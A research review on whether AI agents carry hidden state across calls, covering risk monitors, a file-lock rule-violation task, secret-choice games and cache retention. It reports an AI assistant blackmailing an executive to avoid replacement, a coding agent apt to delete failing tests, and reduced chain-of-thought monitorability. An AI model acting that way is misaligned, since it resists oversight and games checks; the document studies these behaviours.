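If P is the full table of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry for i and "violated" in P multiplied by itself h times:

P(violation within h steps | level i) = [Pʰ]_{i, violated}

Over five steps, the chance from "mild" is 46%. It is 85% for research and communication tasks, but less than 5% for debugging and system administration. The monitor uses a separate table for each task type and raises an alarm when the chance passes a threshold. In 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised a false alarm in 4 of the 34 safe runs.

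This state is part of the analyst's model of the run. If the harness deleted the customers' emails from the agent's context before the last step, the agent could no longer quote them, but SafetyDrift would still label the run "sensitive". Changing one of the twelve rules could also change a finished run's risk level, even though the agent's actions stayed the same.

The labels also do not always match the real danger. The monitor assigns them mostly by which tool the agent used, so it would label the last step a violation even if the agent had removed every private detail from the summary.

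*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to business tasks, pairing harmful and harmless runs that end in exactly the same action. The risk is "latent" only in the sense that this last action does not reveal it. For example, sending a draft campaign to an outside marketing platform may be fine unless an earlier step put internal prices into the draft. A language model that saw only the last action detected 9 of 100 violations. It detected 96 when it also received the earlier steps and records such as approvals, and first worked out the state of the task from them.

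### Representations that follow the text

Other researchers have looked inside models for states that might last from one turn to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, factual errors and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). For each behaviour, they added the probability that it occurs again after a turn in which it occurred to the probability that it stays absent after a turn in which it was absent. If the previous turn makes no difference, the sum is 1. For example, a model that refuses 70% of the time regardless of the previous turn gives 0.7 + 0.3. On one set of harmful requests, the average for three open models was 0.90 + 0.67, or 1.57.

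Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the model's average activations when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. Behaviours with a wider angle tended to persist more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across models and datasets. They describe this as a "geometric trap" that keeps the model in its current behaviour.

However, similar questions had been placed one after another, and two similar requests are likely to get the same response even if the model ignores its earlier answers. Shuffling the topics left the angles about the same but nearly eliminated their link with persistence. A wide angle alone is therefore not enough to keep a model in a behaviour.

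Simhi and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1's answers to the same question after different previous responses. The sums for the two sets of harmful requests were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The samples differ, but the smaller sums suggest that similar questions explain much of the apparent persistence. The previous answer still has some effect, and it is in the text the model reads.

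A conversation can change a model's internal representations even if the model did not write it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. Replaying a conversation written by a different model produced similar changes.

The most detailed evidence concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a direction in the model's activations that they could measure or strengthen. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

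These vectors affect behaviour. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Across the blackmail tests, strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common.

The vectors mainly reflect the emotion that matters for the current passage. In one blackmail run, the "desperate" vector was strong while the model considered its options and decided on blackmail, then fell as it replied to an email praising its work. In a long coding session, the same vector rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

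A model's representation of an emotion can also persist after the words that prompted it. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two messages in which a user's marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard", followed by identical sentences about an anniversary party. In the model's later layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed between the two versions even during the identical sentences, and the difference was especially large just before the reply. The model could compute this difference from the text, because "good" or "hard" appeared earlier in the same input.

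Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that stays active even when a character hides the emotion or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. But it responded weakly to ordinary documents, and its strongest responses were to passages with little emotional content. They suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. If a lasting state exists, they think it may take a more complex form or be implicit in the keys and values, where attention can retrieve it.

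A representation can therefore affect what the model does even if it is rebuilt at every call. For example, reports of five failed tests might activate the coding agent's "desperate" vector, making the agent more likely to delete the tests. The next call includes the same reports, which activate the vector again and keep the risk high, even if no activation carries over between calls.

### What could add to the text

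Although text can raise the risk, it may not produce all of it. For example, the effects of earlier actions can also persist in the agent's environment.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They paused an agent just after it had changed something in a database. The record contained a message saying that the change had either succeeded or failed, and the database separately either contained the change or did not. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task. The table shows how often they completed it:

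| Message in the record | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 45% | 38% |
| "Succeeded" | 28% | 49% |

In the bottom row, both groups began with the same text, but their success rates differed by 21 points. The database could not affect the model's first call, because the input was identical. It could affect later calls through tool results, and it also affected the outcome directly, since a missing change left more work to do.

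Internal state could add to the text in a similar way. The replay test described earlier can check for this by comparing the original agent, which continues from its own cache, to a fresh process that receives the same record.

RogueHandoff-20 does not allow this comparison because Wu and colleagues chose histories that already ended in a harmful call and never measured how often the original agent would make that call from the same point. They note that an agent's response could depend on "hidden-state continuity", which a handoff to another model removes. They suggest capturing naturally occurring failures and replaying them in the same model.

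## Does an agent reuse its earlier reasoning or work the state out again?

An agent that reasons before each action leaves conclusions in its record, such as "beta.log is unlocked, so I can move it next". At the next call, it can read the old conclusion or work out the answer again from the events. To find out which it does, Mouseli and Moayedi used the file-moving task mentioned above, deleting the agent's earlier reasoning and leaving everything else in place.

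### The file-lock task

The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It has eight turns and issues one command per turn.

The first message gives every file's lock setting. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and reports only which file changed. If beta.log starts locked, one report means it is now unlocked, and a second means it is locked again. The agent can also use a turn to check a file instead of working out its lock setting from the record.

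Mouseli and Moayedi used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The first uses standard attention in every layer, while the second also has layers with linear attention, a recurrent design. With the same weights, each model can either write out its reasoning before a command or give the command directly.

The violation rate V is the number of attempts to move or delete a locked file, divided by all attempts to move or delete a file that is still in the log folder. Two differences separate the effect of writing reasoning from the effect of keeping it:

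generation effect = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning at each turn, deleted afterwards)

retention effect = V(reasoning at each turn, deleted afterwards) − V(reasoning at each turn, kept)

All earlier commands and their results stay in the prompt in every condition. The results come from 500 runs per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B:

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
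| No reasoning | 22.8% (130 of 570) | 15.2% (72 of 474) |
| Reasoning at each turn, deleted afterwards | 1.9% (14 of 737) | 4.8% (20 of 415) |
| Reasoning at each turn, kept | 1.4% (10 of 696) | 3.4% (13 of 379) |
| Generation effect | 20.9 points | 10.4 points |
| Retention effect | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

For Qwen3-8B, the retention effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero and, with 95% confidence, is at most 7.6% of the generation effect. For Qwen3.5-9B, that limit is 44%, so its earlier reasoning could matter much more.

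The middle condition is the most informative about persistence because each call starts without the earlier reasoning, and ordinary prefix caching would keep nothing that depended on it. The agent still rarely breaks the rule, so it must be working out the state of the locks again from the events and commands in the record.

Qwen3-8B seems to reuse its earlier reasoning when it is available. It wrote about 3,600 characters of reasoning per turn when it could read its earlier reasoning, and about 8,300 when it could not. Keeping the reasoning hardly changed how often the agent broke the rule.

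Risk also rose over the run for the agents that did not reason. They never broke the rule before the first lock switch, but broke it more and more often afterwards. Their prompts contained every command they had written, so the rise can be explained without carried state.

Of the 112 log-file violations by Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 106 involved a file that the record had last described as locked and that no job had switched since. In those 106 cases, the agent did not act on the right answer even though it was in the prompt, so losing count of the switches does not explain the violations.

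### When keeping the reasoning helps

Earlier reasoning is more useful to an agent that doesn't reason now. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and rebuilt each prompt with different amounts of the agent's earlier writing. "Notes" here are the short replies that the agent wrote after its reasoning, which often repeated its conclusions. The table shows how many of the 400 decisions broke the rule:

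| Model and current decision | Commands only | Commands and notes | Notes and full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, acts directly | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasons first | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, acts directly | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasons first | 4 | 3 | 3 |

For agents acting directly, the short notes provided nearly all of the benefit, though part of that benefit came from the agents doing less. Qwen3.5-9B safely moved 24 log files when it had all its old reasoning but did no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it could reason again but had only its old commands.

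Keeping the reasoning also helped in longer runs, even when the agent reasoned at every turn. With sixteen turns and seven lock switches, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning that was later deleted, and 1.7% with reasoning that was kept. Keeping the reasoning rather than deleting it lowered the rate by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Keeping only the short notes made no difference in these runs. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test why longer runs differ, but an agent that makes 100 calls has far more history to work through than the agent had in either version of this task.

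In one case, retained reasoning appears to have worked as an example to copy. Mouseli and Moayedi ran the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has no chat training, with plain-text prompts. Keeping its earlier reasoning cut violations from 32.4% to 18.9%, a much larger effect than in the chat version. But deleting that reasoning also made the model mostly stop producing new reasoning. When the history showed only commands, it wrote fewer than 20 characters on 82% of turns, compared with 16% when its reasoning was kept.

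### Outdated notes

A note records the state at the time of writing, and later events can make it wrong. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points per model at which the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked. They continued each run in two ways, once with no further change and once with a report that the background job had switched that file's lock. After the switch, moving the file breaks the rule. The table shows how many of the 75 agents moved it:

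| Current decision, with notes kept | Qwen3-8B, no switch | Qwen3-8B, after switch | Qwen3.5-9B, no switch | Qwen3.5-9B, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly | 36 | 31 | 33 | 17 |
| Reasons first | 52 | 21 | 40 | 1 |

Qwen3-8B barely reacted to the report when it acted without reasoning first. The old note made its agents more likely to move the newly locked file, since only 10 of the 75 did so without any notes. Reasoning made both models much more responsive to the report, though Qwen3-8B still got 21 cases wrong.

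They also tested 75 reverse cases, where the note said "locked" and the switch unlocked the file. Across both sets of cases, they calculated update sensitivity, the net share in which the agent's choice changed in the right direction. With notes kept, reasoning raised update sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's errors, the background job had already switched the same file earlier in the run. Some of the reasoning described the lock as switched "again" but still ended with the conclusion that the file was unlocked. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each report with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run of the same cases. The labels did not clearly help agents that acted directly. This suggests that, when reasoning, the model goes through the events and can confuse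 two similar ones, as expected if it is reconstructing the state.

### Where the action gets its information

Reasoning might help simply because it gives the model more tokens to compute with. It might also help by stating where things stand, or by working out what to do. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text just before the command. The filler was a row of dots with as many tokens as the model's own reasoning, and the state table listed every file's correct lock and location. Each entry gives violations out of attempts to move or delete a file:

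| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Filler | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning written for another run | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Accurate state table | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The filler did not help, so extra tokens alone are not enough. Fluent reasoning about a different run did not help either, which shows that the content has to fit the current run's history.

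The state table lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate per attempt from 49% to 32%, but the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the agent attempted far more moves. The agent also checked files 18 times instead of 155. Supplying the correct state therefore removed the need to check but did not stop the agent from moving files that the table listed as locked.

The most direct test, by Mouseli and Moayedi, swapped the reasoning between two histories. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file started out locked, and let the model reason about each. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 45 of 114 unlocked cases and in none of the locked ones. When the locked history was paired with the reasoning from the unlocked one, it moved the file in 43 cases. The same swap raised Qwen3.5-9B's moves of the locked file from 0 to 41 of 104. In these cases, the models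 acted on the swapped reasoning even though the history still showed that the file was locked.

This also held for Qwen3-8B when the background job had switched the lock once, so the agent had to work out the current setting. After the swap, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 39 of 122 cases, up from 4. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in only 12 of 303, up from 7. With its own reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B rarely moved the file in these cases, whether or not it was locked, so the swap could have little effect.

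In just one pair, changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in the finished reasoning changed whether the agent moved the file. In one example, the edited text listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with an instruction not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. The agent's command seems to depend mainly on the plan at the end of the reasoning, not on the facts listed earlier.

Within a call, an agent's written reasoning can override the rest of the record. At the next call, the agent normally makes a new plan from the updated events, so losing the old plan does little harm in this task.

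### Conclusions that exist only in the reasoning

In the file-lock task, an agent can lose its earlier reasoning and still work out the answer, because the events that determine it stay in the prompt. In other tasks, the reasoning may contain something that would take a lot of work to reconstruct, such as a plan for a large piece of code. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such conclusions.

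One study tested an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 260 coding, office, security and web tasks. After each step, the study's method deleted up to 80% of the passages in the agent's latest reasoning, choosing those most predictable to another model, but kept all actions and results. The average score rose from 0.699 to 0.718, while the agent's total input fell by 25.5%. Security was the only area where the score rose, from 0.478 to 0.707. Scores fell in the other three areas, most of all in coding, from 0.770 to 0.706.

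To find out when earlier reasoning matters, one study examined 265 points in 31 tasks at which the harness could shorten the agent's reasoning before the next call. At 52 of these points, the agent had reached a conclusion, such as a plan or constraint, that existed only in its reasoning. At the other 213, it had already recorded any such conclusions in code, a file or another lasting form.

They then looked at whether the agent later worked something out again, did additional reasoning or changed its plan. They call this "future behavioral risk", but it measures repeated or extra work, not rule-breaking. Such behavior occurred after 67.3% of the points with an unrecorded conclusion and 36.2% of the others. When they compared points within the same task, the gap fell to 19.75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.00 to 37.05.

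Losing information between calls would produce this pattern. If a conclusion exists only in the reasoning and the harness deletes it, the next call has to derive it again. If the conclusion is in a file, the agent can read it there. The written copy would matter less if an internal state carried the conclusion from one call to the next.

But the comparison does not show that the loss caused the extra work. An agent in the middle of a difficult plan is likely to have unrecorded conclusions and to keep reasoning, whether or not the harness deletes anything. Comparing moments within the same task removes differences between tasks, but not differences between early planning and later routine edits. The interval also includes differences as small as one point.

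A causal test would delete the agent's earlier reasoning at some points and keep it at others, both for conclusions that exist only in the reasoning and for conclusions also written in a file. Suppose deletion raised the rate of extra work from 50% to 67% for the first kind and from 35% to 36% for the second. The difference between these effects, 17 − 1 = 16 percentage points, would measure how much the written copy reduces the extra work caused by deletion.

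Wang and colleagues deleted reasoning in a few smaller experiments. In an office task, the agent scored 0.872 whether it kept all its earlier reasoning or only the latest part. It scored 0.760 without the latest part and 0.675 without any earlier reasoning. In a separate test that started partway through an office task, deleting all the earlier reasoning lowered the score only to 0.815, but the agent then wrote about four times as much new reasoning.

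In a coding example, the agent had already saved the relevant code to disk. Clearing its earlier reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759, which is consistent with the file having replaced the reasoning. However, the agent wrote about 2.5 times as much new reasoning as it did when its earlier reasoning was kept, so the saved code did not preserve everything the reasoning had provided.

The clearest example involved an error message. When it stayed in the record, the agent went straight to editing the code in all nine trials. When the experimenters hid it, the agent ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again. These interventions are better causal evidence than the comparison of the 265 points, but they cover only a few situations, and Wang and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for them.

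A probe trained on Qwen3.5-9B's activations as it read the agent's context could also predict extra work. Given one point that led to extra work and one that did not, the probe ranked the first higher about 84% of the time. Qwen had only read the record of a task that DeepSeek had done, so the signal was available in the text and did not depend on anything left inside DeepSeek.

### Other models and tasks

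Two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, both from the same developer, are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that other models can behave differently. The study tested eight open models on conversations in which a user asks for a series of actions with software tools. In one condition, the harness deleted the reasoning from all earlier user turns but kept the actions, their results and the reasoning from the current turn.

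Qwen3-8B completed 34.4% of tasks with its earlier reasoning and 34.9% without it. Removing earlier reasoning cut Baichuan-M2-32B's completion rate from 51.8% to 0.5%, or 3 of 573 sessions. Across the eight models, the effect of removal ranged from a gain of 3.9 points to a loss of 51.3. Model size did not predict the effect, since the two other models with 32 billion parameters changed by less than 1.5 points.

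Mouseli and Moayedi's main model is therefore among those that lose the least when their reasoning is deleted. Li and colleagues found that it sometimes made up for the deletion with extra calls. In one extreme case, it took 410 calls to complete a task it had completed in 6 when its reasoning was kept.

Baichuan could still read its earlier actions and results but failed almost completely. In one task it made a single call and then stopped. The experiment does not show whether Baichuan failed because it had lost conclusions it needed or because the history was in an unfamiliar format.

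The evidence is not entirely consistent, even for Qwen3-8B. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, mentioned earlier, found a benefit from retention of roughly 3 to 5% for this model on the same benchmark. If that is a relative change, it amounts to less than two percentage points at the success rates Li and colleagues measured, which is within their margin of error.

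Keeping a model's earlier reasoning can also make its results worse. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of conversation, including persuasion and emotional support. Keeping the reasoning lowered the average result in three and raised it in one.

Newer models raise a different problem because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. draganover's review of such evidence, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), concludes that better text prediction consistently increases this ability.

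A model that could track the locks silently would break fewer rules when acting directly, so writing out its reasoning would help less. There is a hint of this in the Qwen3 family. When the agents that reasoned kept their short notes, reasoning cut violations by 20.5 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and by 11.5 points with the 14-billion one. The 20.9-point generation effect may therefore be a poor guide to how the strongest current models behave.

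If a model reaches a conclusion without writing it down, a harness could not preserve that conclusion by keeping the written reasoning. But the next call can repeat the unwritten computation from a complete record, so more of this computation would not by itself mean that anything survives between calls.

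## Can a model keep a choice it has not written down?

A new call can reproduce an unwritten result only if the text of the conversation determines it. The text doesn't determine an arbitrary secret choice. For example, if a user asks a model to think of a number and reply only "DONE", nothing in the text favours 4 over 9. If the model's later answers all fit one number, and that number varies from game to game, something other than the text must be preserving the choice.

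A secret choice is therefore a better test of persistent internal state than a risk curve. The text alone could explain why a risk curve rises, but in a guessing game the later answers depend on a choice that isn't in the text.

### Hangman in several copies

Baldelli and colleagues, whose Hangman proof appeared earlier, define a class of private-state interactive tasks. The assistant first chooses a secret s from a set of possible secrets. At each round it must then give the reply

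y = R(s, H, x)

where H is the public conversation so far, x is the user's latest message and R is a fixed rule. In Hangman, R gives the positions of the guessed letter in the secret word. In their second task, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and answers questions about symptoms.

One test uses Hangman, with the model keeping the secret word. After a scripted player has taken four turns, the test forks the conversation into six copies that continue separately. In one copy, the player asks the model to reveal its word. In each of the other five, the player asks whether the word is a particular candidate. All five candidates fit the board, and one of them is the revealed word. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word, rejects the other four and has not given the word away earlier.

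The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed:

| What the model can read besides the public conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| A private note, rewritten at every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| A private note, rewritten when the model decides to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |

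The private note is a short text that the harness adds to each prompt and hides from the player. It usually took fewer than 100 tokens, while keeping all the reasoning took about ten times as many. Four existing memory systems scored 0% to 14%. They mostly retrieved facts from the public conversation, such as the rules and guessed letters, but the secret word was not in that conversation.

The note helped less in the illness game. Qwen3-32B scored 18% with a note rewritten at every turn and 12% without one. Baldelli and colleagues found that this model often revealed the illness to the user, which counts as a failure even if the model has retained it.

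### What the proof leaves open

The impossibility proof, illustrated earlier with the words GAME and LATE, assumes that either of two secrets could be the true one. That assumption fails for a model that plays "planet" in every game. The player cannot deduce the secret, because other words still fit the board, but the model can still answer every guess correctly for "planet". GPT-OSS 120B strongly preferred that word when asked to reveal its secret, so the example is realistic.

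The proof also does not imply that a model without a secret must contradict itself. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) studies Bulls-and-Cows, in which a host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the number. A host with no number could avoid contradicting itself by picking, on each turn, a random number that fits all its previous answers and scoring the current guess against it. In simulations, this host's games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. A player could not tell from a single game which kind of host they were playing.

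ChatGPT's voice mode did much worse in the five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played in November 2026. In each game it said that it had chosen a number, but its answers began to contradict each other between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the player guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were correct. When asked for its number at the end, in four games it named one that conflicted with most of its answers, and in the other it said it had forgotten.

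Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program choose and store the number, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before play begins, and score the guesses. The player can check the fingerprint at the end. This solves the practical problem by putting the choice outside the model.

### Twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same situation in twenty questions, where a player tries to identify an object by asking the model yes/no questions. Every object that fits the model's answers remains possible until it names one, because it has not committed to a single object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a classroom version, compares this to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise" variant of the game, in which the object emerges from the questions.

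In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) had models choose a word from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions. A model lost only if it contradicted itself. Three Gemini 2.0 models scored between 82.5% and 95.5%. These scores are weak evidence that the models held a choice, because a model could score this well by checking each new answer against its earlier ones.

Contradictions are also weak evidence that no choice exists. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradiction in 13.5% of 200 games. When the experimenters named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%. Most games still failed with the object in the text,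 so many of the errors must have a cause other than failing to hold the object, though the researchers conclude that holding it is the main difficulty.

*Lying to Win* (2026) uses forked games of twenty questions to look for deception. A model that denies having chosen an object is lying only if it did choose it, so such a test must first show that the model has made a choice.

### Ten copies of one conversation

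In a simpler version of the forked test, a model agrees to think of a number from 1 to 10. An experimenter then copies the conversation ten times and asks about a different number in each copy. The copies should include the model's internal state, because copying only the text would discard any choice stored outside it.

If the model is holding 4 and answers honestly, the copy that asks about 4 gives the only yes. If it has no choice, each copy works out its own answer and there may be no yes at all, or several. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of answering yes. The possible results are:

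| Number of yes answers | Probability without a held choice | With a held choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% | 100% |
| Two or more | about 26% | 0% |

Getting exactly one yes from one set of copies is therefore weak evidence. Ten separate games would be unlikely to each produce exactly one yes by chance, since the probability of that is 0.39¹⁰, or less than 1 in 10,000.

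Huang and colleagues ran a related test on 17 models. They asked about each number in 200 separate trials and added up the ten rates of yes answers. For an honest model with a held choice,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

If a model kept its choice, the total would be 1 for every range. The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the models, which almost always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close, with 1.085, but its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

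A total of 1 is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has kept a choice. The model in the table that answers yes 10% of the time also has a total of 1, although it has chosen nothing. Grouping the answers into sets of copies reveals the difference, because the sum of the averages does not show how often a set contains no yes or more than one.

### Why a favourite number can pass

Even the grouped test can give a false positive. With nearly deterministic sampling, the same GPT-4o version answered yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5% and to 8 in 0.5%. If answers are independent across copies, these rates would produce exactly one yes in about 82% of sets. A model that always answered yes to 7 and no to everything else would pass every time, because each copy would recompute the same preference from the same prompt.

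Changing the range, reordering the options or replacing the numbers with words can expose such a preference. When Huang and colleagues widened the range, GPT-4o also favoured other numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37. Another control is to ask the model to pick a number now, with no mention of an earlier choice. If the answers have the same distribution as those after "think of a number", the earlier instruction may have had no effect.

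Repeated sampling helps if the model's answers vary. Suppose it says 7 in 90% of games and 6 in the other 10%, and the experimenter asks two copies of each game for the number. With a held choice, the two copies always agree. If each copy recomputes its answer, they agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 82%

Copies taken from two different games also agree 82% of the time, whether or not the model holds a choice. Higher agreement within games than between them is therefore evidence that the model holds a choice. If the model says 7 in every game, both figures are 100% and the test cannot show whether it holds one. The experimenter then needs a prompt that produces more varied answers.

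The text must also be the same in every game. The model might reply "Done" in one game and "I've picked a lucky one" in another. The second reply may make 7 more likely, and two copies of that game would then agree more often because they share the reply.

A test can deal with this problem by continuing a game from both the kept state and a state rebuilt from the text, as in the earlier coding agent example. A favourite number or a hint in the wording has the same effect in both continuations, while a choice held outside the text would survive only in the kept state.

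This kind of comparison can detect information that the remaining text lacks. In one experiment in *Thinking Outside the Box*, some models recovered a secret code from a kept cache, while a control given only the recent text could not reliably identify it. But the code had originally appeared in the text, so the models had not chosen it silently.

### Was there a choice to lose?

A model that answers wrongly in a later call may have lost its choice between calls, or it may never have made one. Shkolnikov (2026) tested this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly, followed by the fixed reply "DONE". Shkolnikov saved the internal state at chosen points in the game and restored it before each question, so no state was lost before the model answered.

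The answers were still spread across the ten options. Every run had the same text, including the reply "DONE", and therefore the same internal state, so that state could not hold a different choice in each run. The same would be true of a single continuous generation with the cache intact.

When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another condition, Shkolnikov let the model sample an answer and added it to the history, and the model's later preference matched that answer in about 99% of cases. Both models could reliably keep a choice once it was in the text.

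In an earlier experiment, reported in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose one of ten numbers or objects and then answer yes/no questions. After each turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns in the number game, even with sampling randomness set to zero. Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in an internal belief. But Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice existed and almost none when the prompt contained one, so the changing answers could instead reflect a preference that shifts as the conversation grows.

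Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its answers close to its first one. This reduced how often its answer changed, from 37% to 14%. It does not show that the model learned to hold a choice, because training can also make a recomputed preference less sensitive to later questions.

A model can also make its choice late and use it within one call. Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to repeat, move and remove them. The last remaining number should match one set aside earlier. Before the final question, the model replies only with acknowledgements. Without written reasoning, the models that attempted the task succeeded in 0% to 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded in all 150. It could have picked four numbers after the final question and worked through the whole trick in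 its reasoning, so its perfect score doesn't require an earlier choice.

Gemini 3 provides a clearer case of loss between calls. In a Hangman game that Baldelli and colleagues recorded, the summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY. The user then asked whether the word contained an A. Gemini did not use its written choice in the next call. Its reasoning named JUNGLE as the secret word, and it answered no.

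The Hangman scores support the same explanation. The four models passed 82% to 98% of games when the harness kept their reasoning, and 2% to 12% when it deleted the reasoning between turns. To locate a failure in a new system, an experimenter could have the model write a random choice in its private reasoning and then question it under four conditions:

| Condition | What a correct answer would show |
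|---|---|
| The question comes later in the same generation | The model can use a choice it has written |
| A new call includes the reasoning | The choice survives the call boundary as text |
| A new call omits the reasoning and rebuilds all internal state | The remaining text reveals the choice, or the model has guessed it |
| A new call omits the reasoning but keeps the cache entries computed after it | The cache may preserve the choice, if accuracy is higher than with rebuilt state |

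## Does the cache carry more than the text?

In the guessing games, nothing carried a model's silent choice forward, because every run with the same text also had the same internal state. The cache can hold more information than the remaining text if a system deletes some text but keeps the cache entries that the model computed after reading it. Microsoft Research built a system that does this on purpose.

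### Summaries that keep their original cache

A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem, and its cache grows with every token. To save memory, *MEMENTO* trains models to divide their reasoning into blocks and summarise each block when it ends. The server then removes the block's entries from the cache, and the model continues from the problem and the summaries. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries average 194.

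One problem concerns sequences of integers that start at 4, change by a fixed amount and include both 24 and 34. After the first block, the model's summary contains the conclusion that the fixed amount must divide both 20 and 30, leaving 1, 2, 5 and 10, but the working behind it disappears.

The experiment tested a trained version of Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. In both conditions, the model wrote each summary with the block in view, so the summary's original cache entries depended on the block as well as on the summary's words. In one condition, the server then removed only the block's entries. In the other, it discarded the whole cache and reprocessed the problem and the summaries without the blocks.

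| Cache after each summary | Correct answers | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries' original entries kept | 66.1% | 64 |
| Entries recomputed from the problem and summaries | 50.8% | 8 |

Recomputing the entries cost 15.3 percentage points. With 1,920 attempts in one condition and 240 in the other, the standard error of the difference is at most

√(0.661 × 0.339 / 1,920 + 0.508 × 0.492 / 240) ≈ 0.034

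The 95% interval for these 30 problems is therefore roughly 9 to 22 points. Rounding differences are an unlikely explanation, because in Lorup's experiment rebuilding the cache from complete text changed most continuations but hardly affected accuracy.

The server rebuilt the cache after every summary, and a typical solution can contain six or more blocks. The 15 points are the accumulated effect of all these rebuilds. Each rebuild left the wording of the existing summaries unchanged, but the model could then write different text than it would have with the original cache.

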